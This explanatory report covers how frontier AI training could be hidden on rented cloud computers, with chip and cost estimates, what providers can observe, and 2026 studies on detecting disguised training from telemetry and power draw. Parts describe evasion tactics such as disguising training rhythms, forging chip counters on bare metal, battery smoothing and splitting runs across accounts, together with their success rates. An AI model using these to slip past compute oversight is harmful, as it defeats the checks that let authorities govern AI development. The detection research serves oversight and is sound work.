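# Cloud Providers and Undeclared Frontier AI Training: When Collusion Is Needed and Whether Providers Would Confess

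## What would an undeclared training run on rented computers involve?

An undeclared training run occurs when someone trains an AI model on a scale that a law or international agreement requires them to report, but doesn't report it. Many developers rent the computers from a cloud provider, a firm that sells access to the computing power in its data centres. The developer may have misled the provider about the work, or the provider may be helping to hide it. If the provider is helping, an authority might persuade it to reveal what it knows, much as competition authorities persuade members of price-fixing cartels to report one another.

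### Training runs

A language model like those behind today's chatbots consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets their values. The computers run the model on a batch of text, measure how badly it predicted what came next, adjust the parameters to reduce the error, and repeat with the next batch. Engineers measure the total computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of text, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

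The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs at most 989 trillion such operations a second. A single H100 would need about 190 years for that job, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips. These chips must repeatedly pool their corrections during the run, and the usual training methods need very fast links between them for this. Chips scattered across many offices are therefore much less useful for training than the same number in one hall.

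Few developers can pay up front for a data centre that can train an advanced model. Such data centres have tens of thousands of AI chips, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), and their cost, together with large operators' economies of scale, leads many developers to rent. Some leading AI companies run their own data centres or have close partnerships with a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A developer that is also the provider doesn't need to deceive an outside provider or secure its cooperation, so Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover in-house computing as well.

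### Ways of renting

The simplest way to rent computers is by the hour. A customer opens an account, uses some machines, and gives them back when the job is done. This suits small jobs better than large ones, because a provider seldom has thousands of linked chips idle. For a long run, the customer would normally reserve a cluster by contracting for a fixed number of linked chips over months or years, which usually involves some negotiation with the provider's sales staff and engineers. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (November 2026), a Reuters report, described Chinese companies approaching data-centre operators outside China about such reservations.

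Rentals also differ in how much of the software the provider manages. Often the provider runs a layer of software beneath the customer's programs. In a "bare metal" rental, it supplies the computer, power, cooling and network, and the customer installs the software from the operating system up. This gives the provider fewer ways to observe the work.

A developer can also rent from a reseller, a firm that rents computing power from a provider and rents it out again. The data centre's owner then has the reseller as its customer and may never deal with the developer. These arrangements can be combined. For example, a reseller can reserve a cluster of bare machines and rent all of it to one client.

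Renting chips has a drawback for a developer that wants to hide a training run, because the provider can measure the developer's use and cut it off at any time. A seller, by contrast, loses control of chips once they are sold, as Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Providers bill by the chip-hour, and they can convert chip-hours into a total number of operations. A developer might still rent because it lacks the money or time to build its own data center, or because it cannot lawfully buy the chips. Chinese companies, for example, cannot lawfully buy Nvidia's best products.

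### What "undeclared" presupposes

A training run can be undeclared only if a rule specifies which runs must be reported, by whom and to whom. No treaty with such a rule is in force. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. It contains a full treaty text with commentary, built around a coalition that the United States and China would lead.

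Their definition of a training run is wide. It takes in the first training of a model on large datasets, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and large searches over settings that update the parameters, so a developer could not escape the rule by giving a late stage of the work another name. Size then decides what happens:

- Below 10^22 FLOP a developer needs no permission and makes no report.
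- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP the government of the country must report the run to the coalition's technical body before it begins, with all the code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and from China, physically present at the site, must both approve in writing.
- Above 10^24 FLOP the run is forbidden. For further training of a model that already exists, the ban starts at 10^23.

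The draft also requires any group of linked chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s to be in a facility that the government has declared and that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to move all such clusters into declared facilities. They would also have to update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Smaller groups could stay where they are, as long as nobody links them or moves them between sites to defeat monitoring.

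The two sets of rules support each other. Sixteen H100s at full speed take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and would take two years to reach 10^24. A developer that wanted a much larger model within months would need either a big cluster that no government had declared, or a declared cluster and a false account of what it was doing there. A developer renting computers would more likely need the false account, because Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to know already where the large AI data centres are, and a commercial cloud firm has to advertise its capacity to sell it. Monitors at a declared site would first check whether the chips are training a new model or only running an existing one (inference), which is also what a dishonest customer would most want to lie about.

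Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. The limits are strict by present standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and would have been illegal under them. A milder agreement might allow such runs and require only a declaration. The cloud firm's position would be much the same in either case, since it would be renting out machines for work that the customer had to hide from the authorities.

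The draft places its duties on states. Each government would have to report and halt any forbidden run it discovered in its jurisdiction. It would also need national law to bind the companies there, like the statute the United States passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Whether a cloud firm was liable, and for what, would depend largely on national law.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The United States and China have so far agreed on a dialogue about "super intelligence" and on unspecified "minimum guardrails". Berkowitz (2026) reported the agreement on dialogue after a September summit, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed on the guardrails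 at a further meeting in Shenzhen on November 19.

### Whether anyone has done it

There is no treaty to breach, but a developer might still have secretly trained a frontier model on rented computers. No such case is publicly known as of early December 2026. The closest candidates come from the dispute over Chinese access to American chips.

In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a model that scored close to the best American systems. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Kratsios alleged that the company had bought servers with the chips and had also accessed such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". His wording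 leaves it uncertain whether the chips in Thailand were used for training.

In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) added technical evidence. Training starts from random values, and the way a chip generates them leaves a pattern that survives faintly in the finished weights. The investigators searched for the hardware and starting configuration that would reproduce this pattern, and found matches with Blackwell, Nvidia's restricted generation of chips, in six models, including Kimi K3, from four Chinese companies. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The investigators estimated from the models' sizes that each training run took roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months.

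This is good evidence that the companies had the use of Blackwell chips, but weaker evidence that they rented them. Unemployment Labs did not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone broke export law. The match shows which chips created the starting values, and one can only infer that the same chips did the training. The test was possible because the developers published the models' weights, which a developer that wanted to hide a whole run would presumably not do.

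Renting the chips abroad may also have been lawful. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that American export officials had begun listing the countries where Chinese firms use Nvidia chips remotely, although such use was not illegal. A customer who breaks no rule by renting has less reason to deceive the provider, so these rentals are weak evidence of how a provider would behave under a treaty.

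*Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), published in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a smaller case in which Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud service. This became public only because Reuters journalists read the university's procurement documents. Since no government now requires a general declaration of training on rented chips and few people can check for it, the lack of a known covert run is poor evidence that none has taken place.

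### The parties and what the provider knows

A rented run involves up to four parties. The developer designs the model and controls the training. The provider owns or operates the computers, and a reseller may act as an intermediary between the two. The host government is the government of the state where the data centre is located, and under the draft agreement it is accountable to the other states for what happens there.

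Resellers and small cloud firms have attracted most of the suspicion so far. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has faced scrutiny over whether it helped Chinese customers reach restricted chips, according to AsiaOne. The company denies diverting chips to China illegally. A reseller could knowingly serve a forbidden run on machines rented from a larger firm, and the larger firm might know nothing about it, so "the provider" can mean either company.

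A provider can be in one of three states. It is *deceived* if it believes a false account of its customer or the work, or has had no reason to suspect anything. It is *suspicious but not asking* if it has noticed something odd, such as a customer spending far more than its known business would explain, and avoids the questions that would settle the matter. A large contract gives it a motive not to ask, but courts often treat such deliberate avoidance, called wilful blindness, as equivalent to knowledge. A provider is *knowing* if it is aware that the customer is carrying out an undeclared run above the limit.

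A provider knowingly hosts an undeclared training run only if it knows both that the customer is training a big model and that the customer hasn't declared it. Firms that rent out large clusters of AI chips often know about the training, but they may assume in good faith that the customer has filed whatever the law requires. An authority could remove much of that excuse by letting providers check whether a declaration exists.

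A provider can confess only what it knows, so no reward will get a report from one that has been deceived. Governments have to help such a provider find out, and the usual proposal is know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require providers to establish who a customer is, who owns it and, in some schemes, what it will use the computers for. Egan and Heim take the idea from banking, where such checks are long established, and would apply it to customers who rent computing power above a set amount.

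A provider that only suspects an undeclared training run can report its suspicion, as banks do with odd transactions, but it has no inside knowledge to offer in exchange for leniency until it investigates further. A provider that knows about the run could use a leniency programme, under which the first member of a secret conspiracy to report it and cooperate escapes punishment. Competition authorities use such programmes against price-fixing cartels, hoping each member will fear that another will report first.

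A developer that understood this would rather deceive a provider than collude with one, since every firm it lets into the secret might report it. That works only if the developer can get enough linked chips without anyone at the provider working out what they are for. Even a provider that signed the contract in good faith may grow suspicious months into the run, and one of its engineers may understand the work long before its managers do.

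A provider that wants to confess also needs someone to confess to. If the host government is behind the run, reporting to it tells the authorities nothing new and may endanger the provider's staff. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for protected reporting channels at the coalition's technical body, at least while governments are gathering their chips into declared facilities, so that someone who knows of hidden hardware could bypass the national authorities.

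## How much computing power must be rented, and who can supply it?

A developer that means to deceive its provider still has to order the chips, and a very large order is hard to pass off as routine business. Its size depends on the total FLOP of the run, the peak speed of the chip, the share of that peak the chips reach in practice (their utilisation) and the time the developer allows:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

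### Chips, time and money

Utilisation is well below 100% in practice, because chips wait for data, for one another and for repairs. For a large run 40% is a common assumption. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, put the typical length of a frontier run at about 100 days. Several American rules have used 10^26 FLOP as a threshold, and for a run of that size on H100 chips the calculation goes as follows:

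- An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 396 trillion.
- In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations.
- Dividing 10^26 by that number gives about 29,000 chips.
- Over 2,400 hours those chips use about 70 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour.

The developer would need about 39,000 chips at 30% utilisation and about 23,000 at 50%. The peak of 989 trillion operations per second is for 16-bit arithmetic. It doubles for 8-bit, so a developer that trains partly in 8-bit would need fewer chips, at best about half as many.

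Two dollars an hour is now a low price for an H100. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent, put the hourly price on a one-year contract at $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That index covers neoclouds, the newer and smaller cloud firms that mainly rent out AI chips. At that price, the run would cost about $190 million. Amazon's prepaid blocks cost more, at $5.97 per H100-hour according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which would bring the bill to about $420 million.

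With newer chips the order is smaller but not necessarily cheaper. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 has a 16-bit peak of about 2,250 trillion operations a second, so the same run needs about 13,000 of them. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an implied price of $9.52 per chip per hour in late November, which would bring the cost of the run to about $290 million. A negotiated contract may well cost less. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found a median on-demand price of $5.45 in November for a group of recent chips that includes the B200 but also a much cheaper consumer card. SemiAnalysis noted in the spring that the H100 could still be the best value for training.

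| Size of run | H100s for 100 days | Cost at $2.74 an hour | B200s for 100 days | Cost at $9.52 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | $190 million | 13,000 | $290 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | $19 million | 1,300 | $29 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | $1.9 million | 130 | $2.9 million |

The developer can also rent fewer chips for longer. The total chip-hours stay the same, but a run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 8,000 H100s if spread over a year, or about 5,300 over 18 months. Seferis and Fist assume that no developer would accept more than about 18 months. They would count detection as a success if it could force an evader to take three years or more, because by then the rest of the field would have moved on and governments would have had time to react. A three-year run would need about 2,700 H100s, no more than a 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP.

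### Placing the order

Customers have to negotiate with a provider to rent thousands of linked chips. According to SemiAnalysis, most of the rental market consists of private contracts of at least six months. Large neoclouds want at least a year and prefer two or three. If a developer needed 29,000 H100s for only 100 days but had to rent them for a full year, it would owe about $600 million at the March price of $2.35 per chip-hour, most of it for time the secret run didn't need. It would do better to rent 8,000 for the year and train slowly, or to find other uses for the spare months.

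The biggest contracts last four or five years and cover 50 to 100 megawatts of power or more, which SemiAnalysis equates to roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. AI labs dominate this part of the market. They often rent bare-metal servers and have considerable influence over the cluster's design, including its storage, network and CPUs, so their engineers spend a good deal of time with the provider's before the cluster starts running. Neoclouds also borrow against these contracts to buy the chips, which gives their lenders reason to ask who will be paying.

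A 10^26 run on Blackwell chips would take about half of the smallest of these contracts. It would still be one of the larger deals a neocloud signs, and senior managers would almost certainly approve it. A 10^25 run, by contrast, would need a contract for 1,300 Blackwell chips. That is in the middle of the market, where SemiAnalysis finds smaller AI labs and start-ups renting for one to three years.

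The firm that negotiates with the developer may not own the chips. SemiAnalysis describes hyperscalers that rent a cluster from a neocloud and resell its capacity to an AI lab, because lenders trust the hyperscaler's credit. It has also heard of tenants dividing their clusters and subletting parts. The only company dealing with the end user may then be another AI company with spare chips and no compliance department.

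### How many firms could supply it

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training, because of the cost of equipment, upkeep and electricity. They write that the exact number doesn't matter, because their method depends on providers reporting large jobs to a central body, however many providers there are. But they also rely on the number being small when they argue that it is easy to share data and to inspect a customer wrongly flagged as a trainer. Both would be harder with fifty providers.

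Providers seldom publish how many linked chips they could give one customer, so any count is rough. In 2024 Heim and colleagues listed nine notable hyperscalers: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Apple, Meta, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Apple and Meta have built mainly for their own use, which leaves seven. American export rules limit which chips the three Chinese firms can buy. Neoclouds now belong on the list too. SemiAnalysis reports that contracts of 50 megawatts or more make up a very large share of their business, and it names CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN among the publicly traded neoclouds. If those three can each deliver a cluster for a 10^26 run, the count reaches ten.

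"Fewer than ten" was therefore a fair description of the market in 2024, but it is probably a little low now for runs of 10^26 FLOP and very likely wrong for runs of 10^25. Sarı tracks prices at 75 providers. Many of them surely couldn't assemble 1,300 Blackwell chips on one network, but it would be surprising if fewer than ten could.

AI chips are plentiful. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google. An order for 29,000 H100s is about 1.5% of that.

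A provider that could supply a large enough cluster may not have one free. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s early in 2026, half the providers it asked had none left, and by March customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Prices have risen since, so the shortage has probably not ended. A developer with no established supplier would have to ask many firms, and with each enquiry another sales team would learn that an unknown customer wants thousands of chips. The shortage may also lead such a developer to use sublets and resellers. Even a hyperscaler's largest cluster in one place can be too small. Amazon's H100 clusters go up to 20,000 chips, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), and a 10^26 FLOP training run on that many chips takes about 146 days.

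### Falling compute needs

All of this assumes that a dangerous or valuable model needs roughly 10^26 FLOP to train, and recent evidence suggests that many don't. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. Some of those models advanced the frontier when they came out.

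*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as saying that many of the models used "considerably less", and adds that the totals include the later stages of training. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that the largest Claude models probably did use more. Even so, a provider watching only for rental orders of 10^26 FLOP would have missed several of the year's best models.

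Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, argued that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own therefore misses some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June the company has recommended 10^25 instead. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes its training is more efficient than theirs. If he is right about that, less efficient developers still need to rent more computing power for the same result.

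Unemployment Labs found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, including the highly rated Kimi K3. Its estimate of 500 to 3,000 chips for two to three months implies a similar figure, between 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP at the B200's speed and 40% utilisation.

Behind these numbers is a steady improvement in training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their results on 38 tests. They then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

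C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability for each unit increase in the natural log of compute, F, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. That rise offsets a fall in log F of 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, so the compute needed for the same capability falls each year by a factor of e^1.77, or about six.

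The factor of six is a central estimate and is very uncertain. One Llama family alone gives a factor of about 20, the other two give 4 and 5, and the full range is from no improvement to a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues got about nine when they tracked the models with the best algorithms rather than the most capable models. Seferis and Fist use an older estimate of three. The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and shows how many H100s a developer would need to train an equally capable model in 100 days.

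| Yearly gain in efficiency | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 29,000 | 9,800 | 3,300 |
| Sixfold | 29,000 | 4,900 | 810 |
| Ninefold | 29,000 | 3,300 | 360 |

At the middle rate, and with rents unchanged, the bill falls from $190 million to $32 million after one year and to about $5 million after two. A modest neocloud could then fill an order that only a dozen or so firms could fill today. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or roughly elevenfold in two years. If both trends continue for two years, the order shrinks almost 400-fold relative to the largest data centre.

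The calculation applies to a fixed level of capability. A developer that wants to match the best model of 2028 will probably need a large order in 2028, because the leading labs use both better algorithms and more compute. The calculation also assumes that the secret developer knows the improved methods, many of which the leading labs keep to themselves. Ho and colleagues warn that the gains may depend on scale, which they lacked the data to test. These reservations matter less if the rule is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, as in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Some proposals let developers publish better algorithms freely, on the theory that authorities would watch every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN suggests that Anthropic's figures undermine that theory.

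Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold, but a lower threshold covers more models. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, supported starting at 10^26 FLOP because that excluded every existing model but would cover the next generation, and they wanted the threshold to change as AI developed. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, by the end of 2028. Epoch AI therefore concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time, the opposite of Anthropic's advice.

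The two recommendations address different concerns, one about workload and the other about missed models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) partly resolves the conflict by using the threshold only as a first filter, which leads to notification and closer study of the model. A low threshold is tolerable if an honest developer who crosses it has to do little more than file a form. A ban at 10^24 FLOP, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, has no such easy first step.

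### What a provider learns from the order

A provider that rents out enough computing power for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days must know that it is dealing with a major AI customer. It has negotiated for months over 13,000 or more of the best chips, probably helped to design the network, and agreed a price in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Size alone doesn't prove that the customer is training, since AI companies also rent clusters this large to serve finished models to users. But the provider knows that the customer could train at this scale, and it would be odd if no engineer asked what the machines were for.

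How much a provider knows about a customer training at 10^25 FLOP depends on the provider's size. The customer would rent 1,300 Blackwell chips, for a bill of $20 million to $30 million. That is a large account for a small neocloud, and its managers will know the customer by name. At a hyperscaler it might be one account among many. Somebody there would know about it, but the company as a whole may never have considered what the customer is doing. Either kind of provider could still identify its large customers from its billing records in an afternoon if a rule required it.

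A provider can host a 10^24 FLOP training run without knowing it. The 130 Blackwell chips needed fill about 16 ordinary servers, and plenty of companies rent that many for work unrelated to frontier models. The scheme Heim and colleagues propose targets customers whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so it would not cover a run of this size. A developer that split a larger run among several accounts or firms would be trying to make each piece look like one of these ordinary orders.

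Even the largest order doesn't show whether the customer is training an undeclared model. Thirteen thousand B200s rented for a year could perform about 3.6 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. The customer might use them for one run above a 10^26 threshold, for three runs just below it, or for no training at all, and it might have declared everything correctly. The contract only sets an upper limit on what the customer can train with the rented chips.

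## What can a cloud provider see of a customer's work?

The provider measures use of the rented machines to bill the customer and monitors them for faults, so it learns more than what was in the contract. Heim and colleagues sort the information a provider could have into layers, from the customer's name and payment details down to its code and data. They found in 2024 that providers already collected most of this information, except the code and data.

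### From the invoice to the code

Every provider keeps billing records of how many chips a customer rented and for how long. The customer can hardly falsify these records because the provider does the counting. Like the contract, they only set an upper limit on the customer's computation, because they don't show how much of the chips' capacity was used. For example, 8,000 H100s would perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations in a year if they ran at their 16-bit peak throughout.

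Providers also measure the electricity each machine draws and the data that passes between machines, mainly to find faults and congested links. The traffic between machines can help show which ones are working on the same job, because machines in one training run exchange data constantly, while those on unrelated jobs rarely need to. Traffic in and out of the data centre can help show whether the machines are training a model or serving users. A chatbot service receives questions and sends answers all day, but a training run can go on for long periods with little data going in or out.

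Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) show in *LLMPrism* that a provider can use records of network traffic to work out which chips are running the same job. Their system, which Huawei Cloud developed with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, has run since October 2024 on a training platform with hundreds of internal users and partner organisations. The network switches record when each transfer began, how large it was, how long it took and which machines it connected, but not its contents. The system groups the chips that communicate with one another, then uses the known layout of the machines to join groups that belong to the same job.

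Analysis of one minute of traffic identified 19 training jobs among 2,880 chips, and the internal customers confirmed the result. In five jobs of 1,024 chips each, traffic analysis also correctly showed how the customer had divided the model and the data among the chips, which customers usually don't tell the provider. But the platform exists for training, so these results don't show how well traffic analysis can separate training from other work.

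Counters on the chips record how busy the arithmetic units are and how fast data moves through the memory. Some providers collect these measurements as well. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers in 2023 and 2024 and concluded that providers often use chip and cluster measurements to understand customers' work and tune their services. These measurements can lower the upper limit calculated from billing records. If the 8,000 H100s averaged 40% of their peak speed, the customer performed about 10^26 operations. That is still an upper limit for any single training run, because some of the operations may have been for other jobs.

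Power use is a rougher guide to the amount of computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives an upper limit on the computation that could be hidden behind a given power record. The limit is loose when someone is trying to deceive the inspector, but much tighter if the inspector can rerun the declared work and compare.

Only the code and data would show what the model is learning, and from what material. Providers don't normally inspect them.

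### How a provider would classify the work

Workload classification means inferring from outside measurements what kind of work the machines are doing. It is possible because training repeats a recognisable pattern. Each step consists of a forward pass through the model, a backward pass that works out how each parameter should change, and an update that applies the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power use dips. In a large cluster, the chips typically combine their calculated parameter changes about once a second, and the whole building's power use dips each time. Inference needs only the forward pass, and its load usually rises and falls with users' requests.

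Heim and colleagues describe how a provider might turn this into a routine check. The provider lists the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time, which removes most customers from consideration. It then runs known jobs on that hardware, records the measurements, and uses them to set thresholds or train a classifier. When a customer rents a listed cluster, the provider:

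1. verifies the customer's identity;
2. asks what the cluster is for, and perhaps asks again for each large job;
3. compares the answer with the classifier's result;
4. investigates if the two disagree or the classifier is unsure.

Suppose a customer rents 8,000 H100s and declares that it will serve a finished chatbot. If the cluster's power use rises and falls once a second, day and night, and hardly any data leaves the building, the declaration looks false. One possible innocent explanation is that the customer is running the chatbot over a huge archive of documents, which repeats the same operations in a regular cycle without any users. Asking the customer could settle this more quickly than adding another sensor.

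### Experiments in 2026

Researchers have tested several versions of the automatic check. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, and sampled each once a second. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated what one meter would record for a whole data centre.

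*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that also used a current probe but was trained only on recordings of permitted work. The detector flags anything that looks different from that work, so its designer did not have to guess how a cheater would behave.

| Study | Data | Overall result | Result against disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models, at most 8 chips together | 98.2% accuracy, 3.1% false alarms | 43–87% detected in the hardest cases |
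| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work and 680 of disguised training, one chip | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated five-minute power records | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms | Strongest disguise hid up to 73% of records, but only 13% of runs after a day |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings, one chip | At least 99.9% of training windows detected, one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | Same detection rate for five disguises |

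Accuracy is high against honest customers in all four, but against dishonest ones it depends heavily on the detector's training data. Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they invented disguises and retrained the classifier on them. A classifier trained only on ordinary work caught between 0% and 91% of the disguises in one round. After retraining, it caught every disguise in its training data and most of the others. The range of 43–87% comes from the last round, which assumed the cheat had studied the previous version of the classifier. In Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment, adding a rule that checks for the dip during the parameter update raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%.

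Disguising a training run also makes it more expensive. The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. Slowdowns of that size would raise the rental bill for the $190 million run on H100s to between $260 million and $620 million. The disguise that worked best in the simulations of Kimpson and colleagues didn't slow the chips down, but the model learned less from each operation. In a small trial, training needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. These figures come from small models and may differ at frontier scale. If they hold, a developer that hides the nature of its work has to place a larger order, which is harder to explain.

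None of the tests on real hardware used more than eight chips, while a frontier run uses thousands. Detection may be easier at that scale. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training when it ran on several chips, because the exchange of data between chips gives the classifier more information. But the only result for a whole building comes from a simulation, and batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth out the rhythm in the power draw. Data centres may install such batteries to help the electricity grid, so having them wouldn't prove that a customer or operator meant to hide anything. The provider could instead put its meter between the batteries and the chips.

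### Most alarms would be false

Heim and colleagues, discussing earlier classifiers with about 95% accuracy, warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The difficulty is that covert training is presumably rare. Suppose that providers host 10,000 large jobs whose customers say they are not training, and that five of these are covert training runs. Suppose also that the classifier detects 95% of covert runs and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

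- covert runs flagged: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75
- innocent jobs flagged: 9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 200
- share of flags that are real: 4.75 ÷ 204.65 ≈ 2.3%, or about one in 43

A detector this good would still be useful, because it would cut 10,000 candidates to about 205, with a 77% chance of keeping all five covert runs among them. But an authority that treated every flag as a violation would accuse about 200 innocent customers.

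The rates in the experiments mostly apply to short recordings, whereas a provider can watch a job for months. Watching for longer helps only if the provider combines the recordings sensibly. A single flagged half-minute is very weak evidence, because at Rahman and Tajdari's 3.1% false-alarm rate, the classifier would flag an innocent job in about 90 of the 2,880 half-minutes in a day.

Kimpson and colleagues instead add up the evidence over time and raise an alarm only when the total would be very unlikely for an innocent job. They set a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 jobs, however long they monitor each job, and within a day caught 87% of the runs that used the strongest disguise. At those rates, the 10,000 jobs would produce about ten false alarms and four correct ones.

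Repeated measurement removes random errors but not systematic ones. A customer that processes documents in a training-like cycle will look suspicious every day. The provider would have to clear such cases in other ways, such as checking where the results go or asking the customer to demonstrate the job. Two hundred enquiries across the industry seem manageable, since each concerns a large account. The work would be much harder to manage if a low threshold brought in hundreds of thousands of smaller jobs.

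### Encryption, bare machines and promises

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines what Amazon, Microsoft and Google can see and what they have promised not to look at. All three offer confidential computing, in which the hardware protects a customer's data and code even while the chip is processing them. When a customer turns this on, the provider's staff cannot read the data or code. But the provider still counts the chips, supplies the electricity and carries the traffic, whose size, timing and destination remain visible even when it is encrypted. Confidential computing therefore mainly blocks access to content that providers were not inspecting anyway.

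The same hardware could help an honest customer, because it can produce a signed statement about the software it ran. A customer might use this to prove which data it used, or that it ran a required safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues regard this as promising but not yet proven in commercial use. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have broken Nvidia's version at low cost, and that Nvidia does not claim to protect against advanced physical attacks. A provider helping a customer could carry out a physical attack, which a remote customer can't easily do alone.

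Bare-metal rental also makes chip counters less reliable. The provider normally reads these counters through software on the rented machine, and Monfared and colleagues point out that whoever controls the machine can reset, forge or suppress them. On bare metal, the customer has that control. Rahman and Tajdari assumed that a cloud customer would not, so their results apply to bare metal only if the chips have some protection against tampering. The AI labs with the largest contracts often rent bare metal, so the counters are least reliable for them. To monitor these labs, a provider would have to rely on power meters and network switches outside the machine. The traffic analysis by Jiang and colleagues and the external power measurements are therefore more relevant than the chip readings, even though both methods have gaps.

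Providers have also promised to respect customers' privacy. Amazon agrees not to access or use customer content without consent unless the law requires it, and Microsoft denies its staff access by default. Google's terms are less explicit. Lu found no public evidence that the leading providers examine the models their customers train.

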